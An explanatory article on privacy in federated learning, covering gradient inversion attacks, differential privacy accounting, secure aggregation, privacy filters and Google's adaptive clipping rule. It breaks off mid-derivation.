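# Adaptive differential privacy and gradient masking in federated learning

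## How federated learning leaks data, and how noise and masks protect it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties that do not want to pool it. Each party, such as a phone, a hospital or a bank, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only its changes to a central server. The server combines the changes into an improved model and sends it out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phone keyboards and photo apps in mind. Hospitals have since used federated learning to train diagnostic models together without exchanging patient records.

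Federated learning keeps each party's records where they are, which removes the large risk of a central store that somebody can copy or lose. But the model updates that a party sends depend on its records, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct the records from them. Systems therefore limit the size of the updates, add random noise to them, or hide them behind masks. Most of these protections lower accuracy somewhat. Much research tries to reduce this loss by varying the protection by training round, party, model layer or data sensitivity. Whether this improves on a single well-chosen setting depends on how well that setting already performs.

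### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging. A party that holds data is a client, and training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server picks a random cohort of m clients and sends each of them the current weights $w$, the numbers that define the model.
2. Each client trains on its own data. For every small batch of examples it computes the gradient, a vector that gives the rate at which the model's error changes as each weight moves, and it shifts the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error.
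3. After one or more passes over its data, client $k$ holds new weights $w_k$. Its update is the difference, $\Delta_k = w_k - w$.
4. The server averages the updates, usually counting clients with more data more heavily, and adds the average to $w$.

A client that takes one step sends a single gradient, up to a known factor, while a client that takes many steps sends a sum of gradients, each computed at slightly different weights. McMahan and colleagues let clients take many steps because phones have slow connections, and training needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with single steps. Taking many steps also helps privacy, because a sum of many gradients is harder to separate and fewer rounds mean fewer releases to protect.

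### Who might attack

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey, classifies attackers by what they can see. Someone who controls a client sees the model in every round that client joins. Someone who controls the server sees every message from every client. Engineers see the models that training produces, and once the final model ships to millions of phones, anybody can study it. An "honest-but-curious" attacker follows the protocol and only observes, while a malicious one also tampers with it.

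Papers in this field assume very different attackers. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes a fully trusted server and guards against curious clients who try to reconstruct other participants' data. This is hard for a client because the models it receives already combine everyone's updates. It is easier for a curious server, which receives each update separately without further protection. A malicious server can also alter the model it sends out so that the updates it gets back encode training examples. A protection against one attacker may not work against another. For instance, noise that the server adds after collecting the updates protects clients from each other and from the public, but not from the server.

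### Working back from an update to the data

An attacker can sometimes read private data directly from a client's update. Suppose a model that predicts the next word has some weights for each word in its vocabulary. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) point out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* that the gradient for such a weight can be nonzero only if the client's text contains the word. The nonzero entries of the update then amount to a list of the words the user typed.

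Pictures can leak almost as directly. Each neuron in a fully connected layer takes in the whole input $x$ and computes a weighted sum of it plus a constant, the bias. If $s$ is the derivative of the model's error with respect to that result, then by the chain rule the gradient for the neuron's weights is $s \cdot x$ and the gradient for its bias is $s$. Dividing the first by the second gives $x$ exactly. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proved the general result that in a network of fully connected layers, the gradient determines a single input uniquely, under a mild condition that excludes zero gradients.

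With several examples in the batch, the division returns a blend of all those that activated the neuron. A malicious server can avoid this by inserting a layer in which different examples activate different neurons. *Aegis* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes such attacks that work on large batches, and even when the server sees only the sum of many clients' updates.

Most image models begin with other kinds of layer, and there a curious server has to search. Researchers call the search gradient inversion. Given the gradient $g$ that a client sent, the attacker looks for the input whose gradient would match it:

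$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; d\big(\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w; x, y),\; g\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error, $y$ the label of the example and $d$ a distance between two vectors. The attacker starts from random pixels, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts the pixels to bring that gradient closer to $g$, often repeating this for thousands of steps. The attacker can usually infer the label from the gradient of the last layer.

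*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that this recovers images pixel by pixel and text word by word on small networks. Geiping and colleagues compared gradients by angle instead of distance, added a preference for smooth images, and recovered recognisable photographs from trained networks of realistic depth. They could still recover several images from the average gradient of 100. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes later attacks that handle larger batches, target language models, or exploit leakage that builds up over several rounds.

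Researchers disagree about how well gradient inversion attacks work on real systems. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, tested the attacks under ordinary training conditions and found that they worked only early in training, became much harder as clients took more local steps, and failed against simple measures such as rounding the gradients. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, judged reconstruction unlikely for modern image models when the server follows the protocol, even if the client trains on one image at a time. Their conclusion doesn't cover attackers who have a generative model trained on similar data, and it applies only to images. *SPEAR++* (2025), which presents an attack designed to scale better than its predecessor, says that the conditions under which such attacks are a realistic threat are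 poorly understood.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone would notice a server tampering with the model. Du and colleagues think planted layers are conspicuous and treat these attacks as unrealistic, while Zhang and colleagues assume that a client cannot reliably tell an altered model from an unaltered one. Zhang and colleagues' assumption seems safer for phones, which run whatever model they receive without anyone inspecting it.

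Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning in a pilot to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that inversion might expose sensitive information in the model weights, and the project went no further. Valadi and colleagues, who report the case, add that the Swedish authorities have since become more open to federated learning. Their own experiments used images, while the pilot used tables of patient data, so the results don't settle whether the authority's concern was justified.

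Even without reconstructing the data, an attacker may learn that a given record was used in training, which is enough to show that someone was a patient at a particular clinic. This attack, called membership inference, can work from the finished model alone. Blocking the known attacks one by one therefore leaves many other ways to extract private information. Differential privacy instead limits what an attacker could learn by any method.

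### Clipping, noise and the privacy budget

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes differential privacy (DP) as a technology that quantifies the risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. The definition concerns a randomized procedure $M$, such as a whole training run, and two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's contribution. $M$ satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

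$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of anything an attacker sees. The privacy budget, ε and δ, sets this limit, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, a person's presence can make a result up to about 1.1 times as likely. At ε = 1 the limit is 2.7 times, and at ε = 4.6 it is 100 times. The small allowance δ covers rare cases where the limit fails. The limit holds whatever else the attacker knows, and real attacks usually achieve less than it allows.

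Differential privacy can protect a single training example (record level) or everything a client holds (client level). McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, chose the client level for a keyboard model because a user may type the same password many times, and protecting each occurrence separately does not protect the password. Where the clients are hospitals, each with thousands of patients, the record is often the more natural unit. An ε of 2 at the record level is a very different guarantee from an ε of 2 at the client level, and comparisons between systems often confuse the two.

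The client-level method clips, adds noise and averages. Each client shrinks its update to a clipping threshold C if the update is longer than that, and leaves it alone otherwise:

$$\Delta_k' = \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right)$$

The server sums the clipped updates, now giving every client equal weight. It adds independent, normally distributed noise to each coordinate of the sum, with mean zero and standard deviation zC, where z is the noise multiplier. Then it divides by the cohort size m, which leaves noise of standard deviation zC/m in each coordinate of the average.

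Clipping ensures that adding or removing one client changes the sum by at most the clipping threshold C, which is the sum's sensitivity. The noise is scaled to obscure a change of that size. Without clipping, one client with unusual data could shift the sum by any amount, and no fixed level of noise could obscure every possible shift.

Zero-concentrated DP, a method of privacy accounting, puts a charge ρ on each noisy step. For normal noise the charge is the squared sensitivity divided by twice the variance, $\rho = C^2 / 2(zC)^2 = 1/(2z^2)$, so C drops out. The charges of successive steps add up. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, give the conversion to an ordinary budget, which in terms of ρ reads

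$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

With z = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, one round gives ρ = 0.5 and an ε of at most 5.3. After 100 rounds in which every client takes part, ρ reaches 50 and the bound on ε rises to 98, which is too high to guarantee meaningful privacy.

Random sampling makes the scheme workable. If the server selects each client with a small probability in each round and keeps the selection secret, a given client takes part in few rounds and loses much less privacy. For a million clients, an expected cohort of 1,000 and z = 1, McMahan and colleagues calculated a bound on ε of 1.17 after one round, 1.28 after a thousand and 8.13 after a million.

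### How the noise compares with the signal

With C = 1, z = 1 and a model with a million weights, the noise in the averaged update has a norm (length) of about 1000/m, because a vector of $d$ independent random numbers with standard deviation $s$ has a norm of about $s\sqrt{d}$. Without the noise, the averaged update has a norm of at most 1, because each individual update does.

| Cohort size m | Noise per weight | Norm of the noise | Largest possible norm of the averaged update |
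|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1 |

Noise with the same norm as the signal does less damage than its size suggests, because it points in a new random direction every round. Over T rounds, the accumulated noise grows roughly as √T, while a signal that keeps its direction grows as T. After 100 rounds with a cohort of 100, the noise adds up to a norm of about 100, which a perfectly steady signal could just match. Real updates are less steady and shrink as the model improves.

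The same arithmetic applies to the 2017 keyboard model, which had 1.35 million weights. With C = 20, cohorts of 100 and z = 1, each weight in the average needed noise of 0.2, which McMahan and colleagues say "destroys accuracy". The noise vector would have had a norm of about 230, while the averaged update's norm was at most 20. With C = 15 and cohorts of 1,250, the noise per weight fell to 0.012, giving a norm of about 14 against at most 15 for the update, and the model predicted the next word correctly 16.33% of the time. With cohorts of 5,000, accuracy was 17.49% at ε = 4.6, compared with 17.62% for the model without protection. These accuracies are estimates from runs with 100 clients and the same noise per weight, made after a check showed that cohort size by itself made hardly any difference.

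Larger cohorts require more computation, and the private model needed about 60 times as much as the ordinary one. A larger cohort from the same population also means that each client takes part more often, so sampling protects it less. With a million clients and z = 1, going from 1,000 to 10,000 clients per round cuts the noise tenfold but raises ε after a thousand rounds from 1.28 to 3.06. A consortium of twenty hospitals cannot use a larger cohort, and the choice of C and z hurts most in such small federations.

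Starting from C = 1 and z = 1, with the charge for one round before any gain from sampling, the options look like this:

| Change | Noise in the average | Distortion from clipping | Privacy charge ρ per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve C, keep z | Halves | Grows if updates exceed the new C | Stays at 0.5 |
| Halve z, keep C | Halves | Stays the same | Rises from 0.5 to 2 |
| Halve C, double z | Stays the same | Grows if updates exceed the new C | Falls from 0.5 to 0.125 |

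Halving the clipping threshold C halves the noise, but this does not always help. If every update has a norm of 0.3, lowering C from 1 to 0.5 halves the noise without clipping anything. If every update has a norm of 5, both thresholds clip all of them, so the signal halves along with the noise and nothing improves. When only some updates exceed C, clipping distorts the average, because clients with long updates lose part of their influence while clients with short ones keep all of theirs. The best C therefore depends on the length of the updates, which differs between clients and changes during training. In McMahan and colleagues' runs, values of C between 10 and 12.6 worked well early on, but after 4,885 rounds, switching to 7.9 and reducing the noise in proportion worked better, with no additional privacy loss.

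### Who adds the noise

*A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) distinguishes central, local and distributed models of trust. In federated learning, these models differ mainly in who adds the noise.

Under central differential privacy (DP), the server adds noise once, to the sum of the clients' updates. The clients must trust the server with their unprotected updates and trust it to add the noise.

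Under local DP, each client adds noise to its update before sending it, so the server never holds a clean update. This makes the average much noisier. If each of m clients adds noise of standard deviation zC, the combined noise has standard deviation zC√m in the sum and zC/√m in the average. In the example with a million weights and a cohort of 10,000, the noise in the average then has a norm of 10 instead of 0.1. Strictly, the noise should be twice as large for the same privacy loss, since local DP compares any two updates a client might send, and these can lie 2C apart.

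Distributed DP splits the noise among the m clients. Each client adds noise of standard deviation zC/√m, so the noise in the sum has standard deviation zC, the same as under central DP. One client's share is far too small to protect that client, so the scheme works only if the server cannot see the individual updates. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, hides them from the server.

In secure aggregation, every pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, for each coordinate. One client adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it. Suppose three clients hold the values 5, 2 and 4 and calculate modulo 100, adding or subtracting 100 until the result is between 0 and 99. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 37, clients 1 and 3 share 81, and clients 2 and 3 share 14. Client 1 sends 5 + 37 + 81 = 123, which becomes 23. Client 2 sends 2 − 37 + 14 = −21, which becomes 79.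 Client 3 sends 4 − 81 − 14 = −91, which becomes 9. Each number looks random to the server, but they add up to 111, which becomes 11, the sum of the original values.

When a phone drops out, its masks no longer cancel. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, every client splits its secrets into shares and gives them to the others, so that the remaining clients can help the server remove the leftover masks. However, a server could falsely claim that a client had dropped out in order to remove its masks. Each client therefore adds a second mask of its own, and the others reveal shares for one of its two masks but never both. With about a thousand clients and a million coordinates, the protocol uses 1.73 times the traffic of sending the plain values. Because every client is paired with every other, the server's workload grows with the square of the number of clients. *DisAgg* (2026) describes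 a later version that pairs each client with only a few neighbours, which brings the growth close to linear.

Secure aggregation hides the clients' updates but leaves their sum unchanged. The sum can itself leak data, so researchers combine secure aggregation with noise. Masks need whole numbers, so Kairouz and colleagues had clients round their updates and add noise from a discrete version of the normal distribution. With 16 bits per value, they nearly matched the accuracy of noise added centrally. Clients that drop out or cheat remove their shares of the noise, so the privacy guarantee weakens gradually as their number grows.

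### Two ambiguous terms

"Sensitivity" has two meanings that papers on adaptive protection can easily confuse. Formal sensitivity is the most that one person's or client's data can change a computed quantity, and after clipping it equals the clipping threshold C. Data sensitivity is how harmful disclosure would be, in the judgement of a person, an institution or a law. NIST's glossary defines *sensitivity* as "a measure of the importance assigned to information by its owner". A blood group and an HIV test result have the same formal sensitivity if both are clipped to the same threshold, but very different data sensitivity. The noise formula uses formal sensitivity directly, but no formula converts data sensitivity into a value of ε, so someone has to choose one.

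"Gradient masking" covers three unrelated techniques:

- A pruning mask sets some entries of a gradient to zero before the client uses or sends it. Zhu and colleagues named pruning the most effective defence against their own attack that leaves the training setup alone. Pruning discards information and by itself gives no DP guarantee.
- The random masks of secure aggregation cancel in the sum. They cost no accuracy beyond rounding and do nothing to limit what the sum reveals.
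- A decoy gradient is one that the client computes on synthetic examples and adds to its real update, so that an attacker recovers a blend of real and invented data. It stays in the sum and becomes part of what the model learns. Zhang and colleagues call this a masking gradient.

In research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model, gradient masking instead means a defence that denies attackers useful gradients for finding such inputs.

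### What a system can adapt

A system with fixed protection chooses its settings once, before training. An adaptive one can vary any of these:

- the clipping threshold C, which trades noise against distortion;
- the noise multiplier z, which trades noise against privacy budget;
- the sampling rate, which sets how often each client takes part;
- the budget of each client or record, so that some get stronger protection than others;
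- the mask, meaning which entries of the gradient to drop or how many decoys to add.

Adaptive differential privacy can adjust the clipping threshold and noise level based on the round number, the model layer, the length of the clients' updates, the progress of the model's accuracy, an estimate of how much an attacker could reconstruct, or the data sensitivity declared by the owners. The round number and layer layout are public, so a schedule that depends only on them reveals nothing about anyone. The length of an update depends on private data, so a threshold or noise level based on it can reveal some of that data.

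## When changing the noise itself reveals data

Leaks through a system's settings use the same privacy budget as leaks through its updates, so it helps to first understand how privacy loss accumulates over many rounds.

### Adding up the cost of many rounds

The privacy charge of the clipped sum, 1/(2z²), is one case of a formula that covers any quantity released with normal noise. If the formal sensitivity is Δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the charge is

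$$\rho = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Random sampling of clients lowers the charge, by an amount that takes a longer formula to work out.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain client took part. The privacy loss of a result is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the client to its probability without. If the client's contribution is as large as Δ allows, the privacy loss of round t follows a normal distribution with mean ρₜ and variance 2ρₜ. Each round uses fresh noise, so the means and variances add across rounds. When the ρₜ sum to ρ, the total privacy loss has mean ρ and standard deviation √(2ρ). It exceeds ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) with probability less than δ, which gives the conversion from ρ to ε.

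The privacy bound depends only on the total privacy loss, so the server can divide that total unevenly across rounds. A total of 0.5 allows 100 rounds at z = 10, or 50 rounds at z = 15.8 followed by 50 at z = 7.9. Both plans have the same bound, ε ≤ 5.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵, but they may produce models of different quality.

### Three safe ways to adapt

The simplest way to keep changes in the noise from revealing data is to set the noise schedule without using the data. In *When to Spend Privacy*, Biccari and Song (2026) prove that the total privacy loss under such a schedule is just the sum of the losses at each step, however elaborate the calculation behind the schedule. They compute an optimal schedule from a model of the training process that uses no private data. If a team tries five schedules on the clients' data and keeps the best one, that schedule is data-dependent, even though the team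 fixes it before the final run.

A server can also base its next noise setting on results that are already private, such as the noisy averages and the models it builds from them. Differential privacy still holds after any further computation that does not go back to the data. A server may therefore test the current model on public images and reduce the noise when accuracy stalls, and this choice reveals nothing more about the clients than the noisy averages already did. The server cannot use the accuracy that clients measure on their own data or the average before noise, which it holds in memory under central DP, because neither is private. The total privacy loss is not known in advance, so the server has to track it and stop before it exceeds the limit.

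Some rules for setting the noise need information that only the private data contain. The server can get it through a separate noisy query and add that query's privacy loss to the total. Biccari and Song show that if choosing the schedule incurs a privacy loss of ρ₁, and using any schedule that could be chosen incurs at most ρ₂, the total is at most ρ₁ + ρ₂.

Such queries can add little privacy loss. Suppose the server estimates the share of clients whose updates are longer than C. Each client answers 1 or 0, so one client changes the count by at most 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 10 gives a privacy loss of 1/200 = 0.005. This is a hundredth of the loss from a training round at z = 1. In a cohort of 1,000 clients, the noise adds an error of about one percentage point to the share. Google uses a query of this kind to set the clipping threshold for its phone keyboard.

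### Why noise cannot follow the update

Letting each client scale the noise to its own update, with a standard deviation of z times the update's norm instead of zC, gives no privacy guarantee, although less of the signal would be lost because small updates would get little noise.

Consider a client whose update is zero. Its noise is zero too, so it sends exactly zero every time. A client with any other update adds noise and sends exactly zero with probability 0. Let S in the definition of differential privacy contain only the result "zero". The definition then requires

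$$1 \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \delta$$

No finite ε satisfies this unless δ is 1, and a δ of 1 permits anything.

Zero updates are common when clients scale the noise separately for different parts of the model. If a next-word model scaled the noise separately for each word's weights, the updates for unused words would be exactly zero and the others would be noisy, so the server could again identify the words the user had typed.

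If a client adds a little noise even to a zero update and keeps the noise level secret, the exact zeros disappear, but the leak remains because an observer can estimate the noise level from the noisy update. Each coordinate is a small signal plus noise, so the average of the squared coordinates is close to the noise variance. With d coordinates, the estimate of the standard deviation has a relative error of about 1/√(2d), or 0.07% for a million coordinates. The signal barely affects the estimate when it is small in each coordinate. For example, if the noise's standard deviation in each of a million coordinates equals the norm of the whole update, the update contributes about one millionth of the sum of squares.

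Anyone who knows the rule can then work back from the noise level to the norm of the update. The difference between norms of 1 and 1.01 is 14 times the error of the estimate. The average privacy loss from the noise level alone is about 100, compared with 0.5 for a whole training round at z = 1. A large norm often means the model fits the client's data badly, so the norm can identify clients with unusual data.

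Researchers knew a version of this problem before federated learning existed. Formal sensitivity is the most that one record can change the answer on any possible dataset, while local sensitivity is the most it can change the answer on the dataset at hand. Local sensitivity is often much smaller, so scaling the noise to it would usually add less noise, but *Recursive Mechanism* (2013) warns that the amount of noise might then leak information. *Individual Differential Privacy* (2016) demonstrates this failure with a median. For example, the median of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 is 0 and stays 0 if any one number changes, so the rule adds no noise and returns exactly 0. If one 0 becomes 1, the median of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 is still 0, but one more change could move it to 1. The rule therefore adds noise, and the answer is almost never exactly 0. An observer can thus distinguish two datasets that differ in only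 one record, even though their medians are the same.

The usual fix, smooth sensitivity, replaces local sensitivity with an upper bound whose logarithm changes only slightly between neighbouring datasets. This works when neighbours are similar, but it helps very little under local DP, where any two updates a client might send count as neighbours and the bound can therefore hardly vary. With a million coordinates, a 0.07% difference in the noise level already causes as much privacy loss as a training round at z = 1. A client that protects itself therefore has to clip to a threshold C that does not depend on its own update, and add noise of standard deviation zC even when the update is zero.

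### Filters and odometers

Standard composition theorems add up the privacy loss of many steps. They let each step depend on earlier results, but they assume that the number of steps and the privacy budget of each are fixed beforehand. In *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) studied what happens without that assumption. For example, an analyst might keep asking noisy questions until an answer passes some threshold. That could take three questions or three million, so no ε fixed in advance describes the procedure.

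Privacy filters and privacy odometers track privacy loss when the noise at each step can depend on earlier results. A privacy filter starts with a total budget and permits or blocks each step before it runs. If the probability that it lets the privacy loss exceed ε is at most δ, the whole interaction is (ε, δ)-DP. A privacy odometer needs no preset budget and reports a running upper bound on the privacy loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of its reported bounds hold simultaneously.

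A filter based on ρ is easy to run. Suppose the limit on total ρ is 0.5 and the server starts at z = 10, which adds 0.005 per round. After 60 rounds the total is 0.3 and accuracy on a public test set has stalled, so the server switches to z = 5, which adds 0.02 per round. The filter allows ten more rounds, so training ends after 70 rounds with the same guarantee as 100 rounds at z = 10.

It is less obvious that the guarantee holds when the analyst decides when to stop after seeing results. Total privacy loss moves up and down like a random walk. A bound that fails with probability δ at any given round is more likely to fail at some round during a long run, and the analyst can stop at that round. Rogers and colleagues constructed an analyst who repeats a tiny query and stops as soon as the accumulated loss crosses a threshold.

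*Privacy Odometers and Filters: Pay-as-you-Go Composition* proves that adding up the ε of each step remains valid even when the analyst chooses each ε after seeing earlier results. Advanced composition, under which ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, does not remain valid in that case. A filter can still match its growth rate, with worse constants, because it only has to enforce one preset limit on the total privacy loss. An odometer has to give a valid bound on the running total at every step, and in some settings that bound must be looser by a further factor. In the paper's construction this factor never exceeds √(log log n) for a dataset of n records, and it disappears when δ is much smaller than 1/n, as it normally is.

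Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed most of the remaining penalty for adaptive choices. Their filter adds up the privacy bounds for each step and stops before the next one would take the sum above ρ. The proof tracks a quantity that grows with the privacy loss and shrinks as the bounds add up. This quantity never rises on average, whatever settings the analyst chooses next and whenever the process stops. The final guarantee depends only on the sum of the bounds, as with a fixed schedule.

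To see what these results are worth, take 100 steps that each have an ε of 0.1, with an overall δ of 10⁻⁵. The published formulas give these bounds:

| Accounting rule | Can budgets change during the run? | Bound on total ε |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | Yes | 10.0 |
| Advanced composition | No | 5.3 |
| 2016 filter | Yes | 8.0 |
| 2016 odometer, for a million records | Yes | 10.4 |
| 2023 filter | Yes | 5.3 |
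| 2023 "mixture" odometer, tuned for small totals | Yes | 5.8 |

The 2016 odometer gives a looser bound here than simple addition, despite its better growth rate. The 2023 filter adds nothing to the privacy bound, and the 2023 odometer adds about a tenth. Whitehouse and colleagues give three odometers because none is tightest in every case. One is best near a total chosen in advance, another when the total is small, and the third over very long runs.

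A filter usually suits federated training better, since the operator can fix the privacy budget before the first round. Changing z during training then adds almost no privacy loss beyond that from any private information used to decide on the change.

### Where adaptive accounting still fails

The charge ρ is a convenient summary, but it loses some precision. Exact accounting tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss and often proves a smaller ε for the same noise. However, two groups independently showed in 2026 that a filter that composes the steps exactly and stops at the budget is not valid in general.

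*f-Differential Privacy Filters* (Tran, Koskela and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with normally distributed noise and random sampling, both standard in private machine learning. In it, a training run can continue in two ways. One leaks more to an attacker who tolerates almost no false alarms, and the other leaks more to an attacker who tolerates many. Each continuation alone would stay within the privacy budget. But a rule that picks between them after seeing the first result can combine the weaknesses of both, so that the whole run exceeds the budget without the filter detecting it.

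Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* that exact accounting is safe for every budget only if all the possible steps, and all their combinations, can be ranked from more to less private. This excludes nearly all realistic sets of queries. They also show that, for an (ε, δ) budget, the true parameters are worse than the intended ones by at most a factor that grows polylogarithmically (as a power of the logarithm) in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of rounds.

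Filters based on ρ, on the related Rényi measure or on Gaussian DP remain valid, but if a paper's method adapts its noise to earlier results and computes ε with an exact accountant, that ε needs further justification. Tran and colleagues offer an approximate filter for sampled normal noise, but it understates the privacy loss at realistic sampling rates. Regehr and colleagues made a more usable gain by improving the Gaussian filter, which now allows on average about 1.57 times as many simple queries (those with δ = 0) in the limit of many queries.

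*An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) compares filters that use only the plan, filters that use the settings observed during the run, and filters that also use the noisy results. For some specially constructed processes, each additional level of information allows arbitrarily many more releases under the same guarantee, but these examples do not show how much federated training would gain. Using the results is also risky because the stopping time then reveals information about them, and some natural stopping rules break the guarantee. *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (2026) constructs a valid filter that uses the results, though its parameters are difficult to choose. The federated filter in the example above avoids the problem because it counts only the value of z in each round.

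Federated systems may run several private procedures at once, such as training alongside a query about the lengths of updates. Haney, Shoemate and colleagues (2023) proved in *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters* that filters and odometers valid for single queries stay valid when an analyst interleaves several ongoing procedures. The result covers (ε, δ)-DP and Rényi DP, among others.

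Some operators prefer to fix the accuracy they need and use whatever ε that requires. The final ε then depends on private data, so publishing it can reveal information about that data. In *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity*, Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2026) treat the reported ε as part of the output that needs protection. They found that one earlier definition allowed an attacker to weaken the guarantee just by processing the output, and proved that a version based on Rényi divergence does not. Their method can raise ε step by step until a model reaches a target accuracy on a private validation set, and it accounts for the privacy loss from the accuracy checks.

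### Three questions for any adaptive scheme

Mistakes of this kind turn up in working software. *DPrivBench* (2026), a test of how well language models reason about differential privacy, lists settings and stopping rules that depend on unprotected private data among its four types of error. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), an audit of privacy libraries, found several examples. Its cases show why each of these questions is worth putting to an adaptive scheme:

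1. What does the scheme read? Private inputs are easy to overlook. In one function that prepares a model for private training, the expected batch size came from the number of records in the private dataset, which the auditors count as a violation when the dataset is small. Even a person's choice of budget can be a private input, if it depends on a diagnosis.
2. Is that reading private? A synthetic-data engine decided which branch of its code to run by looking at raw statistics. A linear regression routine revealed whether a given label occurred anywhere in the training data.
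3. Is its cost counted? In the same synthetic-data engine, two routines each added noise and each spent ε, but the accounting recorded only one of them.

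## Google's keyboard: clipping at a privately estimated quantile

Researchers at Google developed the noisy count of long updates, which lets a server adjust the clipping threshold C with little loss of privacy. In tests on six learning tasks, this method usually matched the best fixed threshold without a search for one. The researchers then tried it on Gboard, the company's phone keyboard, where Google's engineers came to prefer estimating a good threshold in small trial runs and then keeping it fixed.

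### Why the threshold is hard to choose in advance

The best C balances distortion from clipping against noise, so it depends on the length of the updates. That length depends on the model, the error function, the amount of data on each device and the client's learning rate, which sets the size of its local training steps. In *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (2019), Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues measured update lengths on six tasks. Leaving out the shortest and longest tenth of the updates, they found lengths from 0.22 to 135, a factor of about 600.

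Within a single task, predicting text from Shakespeare's plays, update lengths ranged from 0.25 to 3.6. The developers of the 2017 keyboard model improved it by lowering the clipping threshold C late in training, but they found this by trial and error. Guessing a whole schedule for C in advance is even harder than guessing one good value.

The threshold also interacts with the server's learning rate, the factor by which the server multiplies the average update before adding it to the model. If C clips every update, halving C and doubling the learning rate gives exactly the same step with the same noise, so a team has to tune the two together. Each trial on real phones can take weeks, and each trial on private data reveals a little more about that data.

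### One extra bit from each client

Andrew and colleagues fix a quantile instead of a length. The γ quantile of the update lengths is the length that a share γ of the updates do not exceed, so γ = 0.5 gives the median. A target of this kind means the same thing whether typical updates have a length of 0.3 or 100. Each round goes as follows:

1. The server sends the model and the current threshold C to the cohort.
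2. Each client trains and compares the length of its update with C. It sets a bit to 1 if the update is no longer than C, and to 0 otherwise.
3. The client clips its update to C and sends it together with the bit.
4. The server sums the clipped updates and adds noise as usual. It also sums the bits, adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma_b$, and divides by the cohort size m. The result, $\tilde b$, estimates the share of updates that C left alone.
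5. The server lowers C if this share is above the target γ, and raises C if it is below:

$$C \leftarrow C \cdot \exp\big(-\eta_C(\tilde b - \gamma)\big)$$

The constant $\eta_C$ sets how fast C moves, and Andrew and colleagues use 0.2. Suppose C = 1, the target is the median, and 90% of the updates have norm at most C. The exponent is −0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = −0.08, so C becomes exp(−0.08) ≈ 0.92. In the next round slightly fewer updates will have norm at most C, and C keeps falling until about half of them do.

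The rule is a form of gradient descent. For an update of length $X$, define a penalty for a badly placed threshold:

$$\ell(C;X) = \begin{cases}(1-\gamma)(C-X) & \text{if } X\le C\\ \gamma\,(X-C) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The quantile loss has slope 1 − γ in C when a client's update fits under the threshold and −γ when it does not. Averaged over all clients, the slope is the share whose updates fit, minus γ, which is zero when C is the γ quantile of the update lengths. The server needs only this share to adjust C, so clients don't have to report the lengths of their updates.

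The update multiplies C by a factor, so C moves by a percentage whatever its scale. Plain gradient descent would instead subtract $\eta_C(\tilde b - \gamma)$ from C, which is slow when C should be 100 and starts at 0.1, and can overshoot below zero when C should be 0.001. If C clips every update, it grows by about 10% per round and takes roughly 25 rounds to rise tenfold. Andrew and colleagues recommend starting with a low C, and they used 0.1 for every task, because a high start can add enough noise to wreck the model before C comes down, while a low one only slows a few rounds.

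How fast the threshold adapts depends on the target quantile γ. With γ = 0.9, a threshold that is far too low grows by about 20% per round, but one that is far too high shrinks by only 2% per round and needs about 115 rounds to fall tenfold. Starting too high is therefore even worse when the target quantile is high.

### What the count costs

The noisy count uses part of each round's privacy budget, so the updates have to get slightly more noise to keep the total the same. Clients can make the count cheaper by sending −½ or +½ instead of 0 or 1, and the server corrects for the shift afterwards. Adding or removing one client then changes the sum by ½ at most, and the charge is $(1/2)^2/(2\sigma_b^2) = 1/(8\sigma_b^2)$. Let z be the noise multiplier whose guarantee the whole round should have, and $z_\Delta$ the one that the server actually applies to the updates. The charges have to add up:

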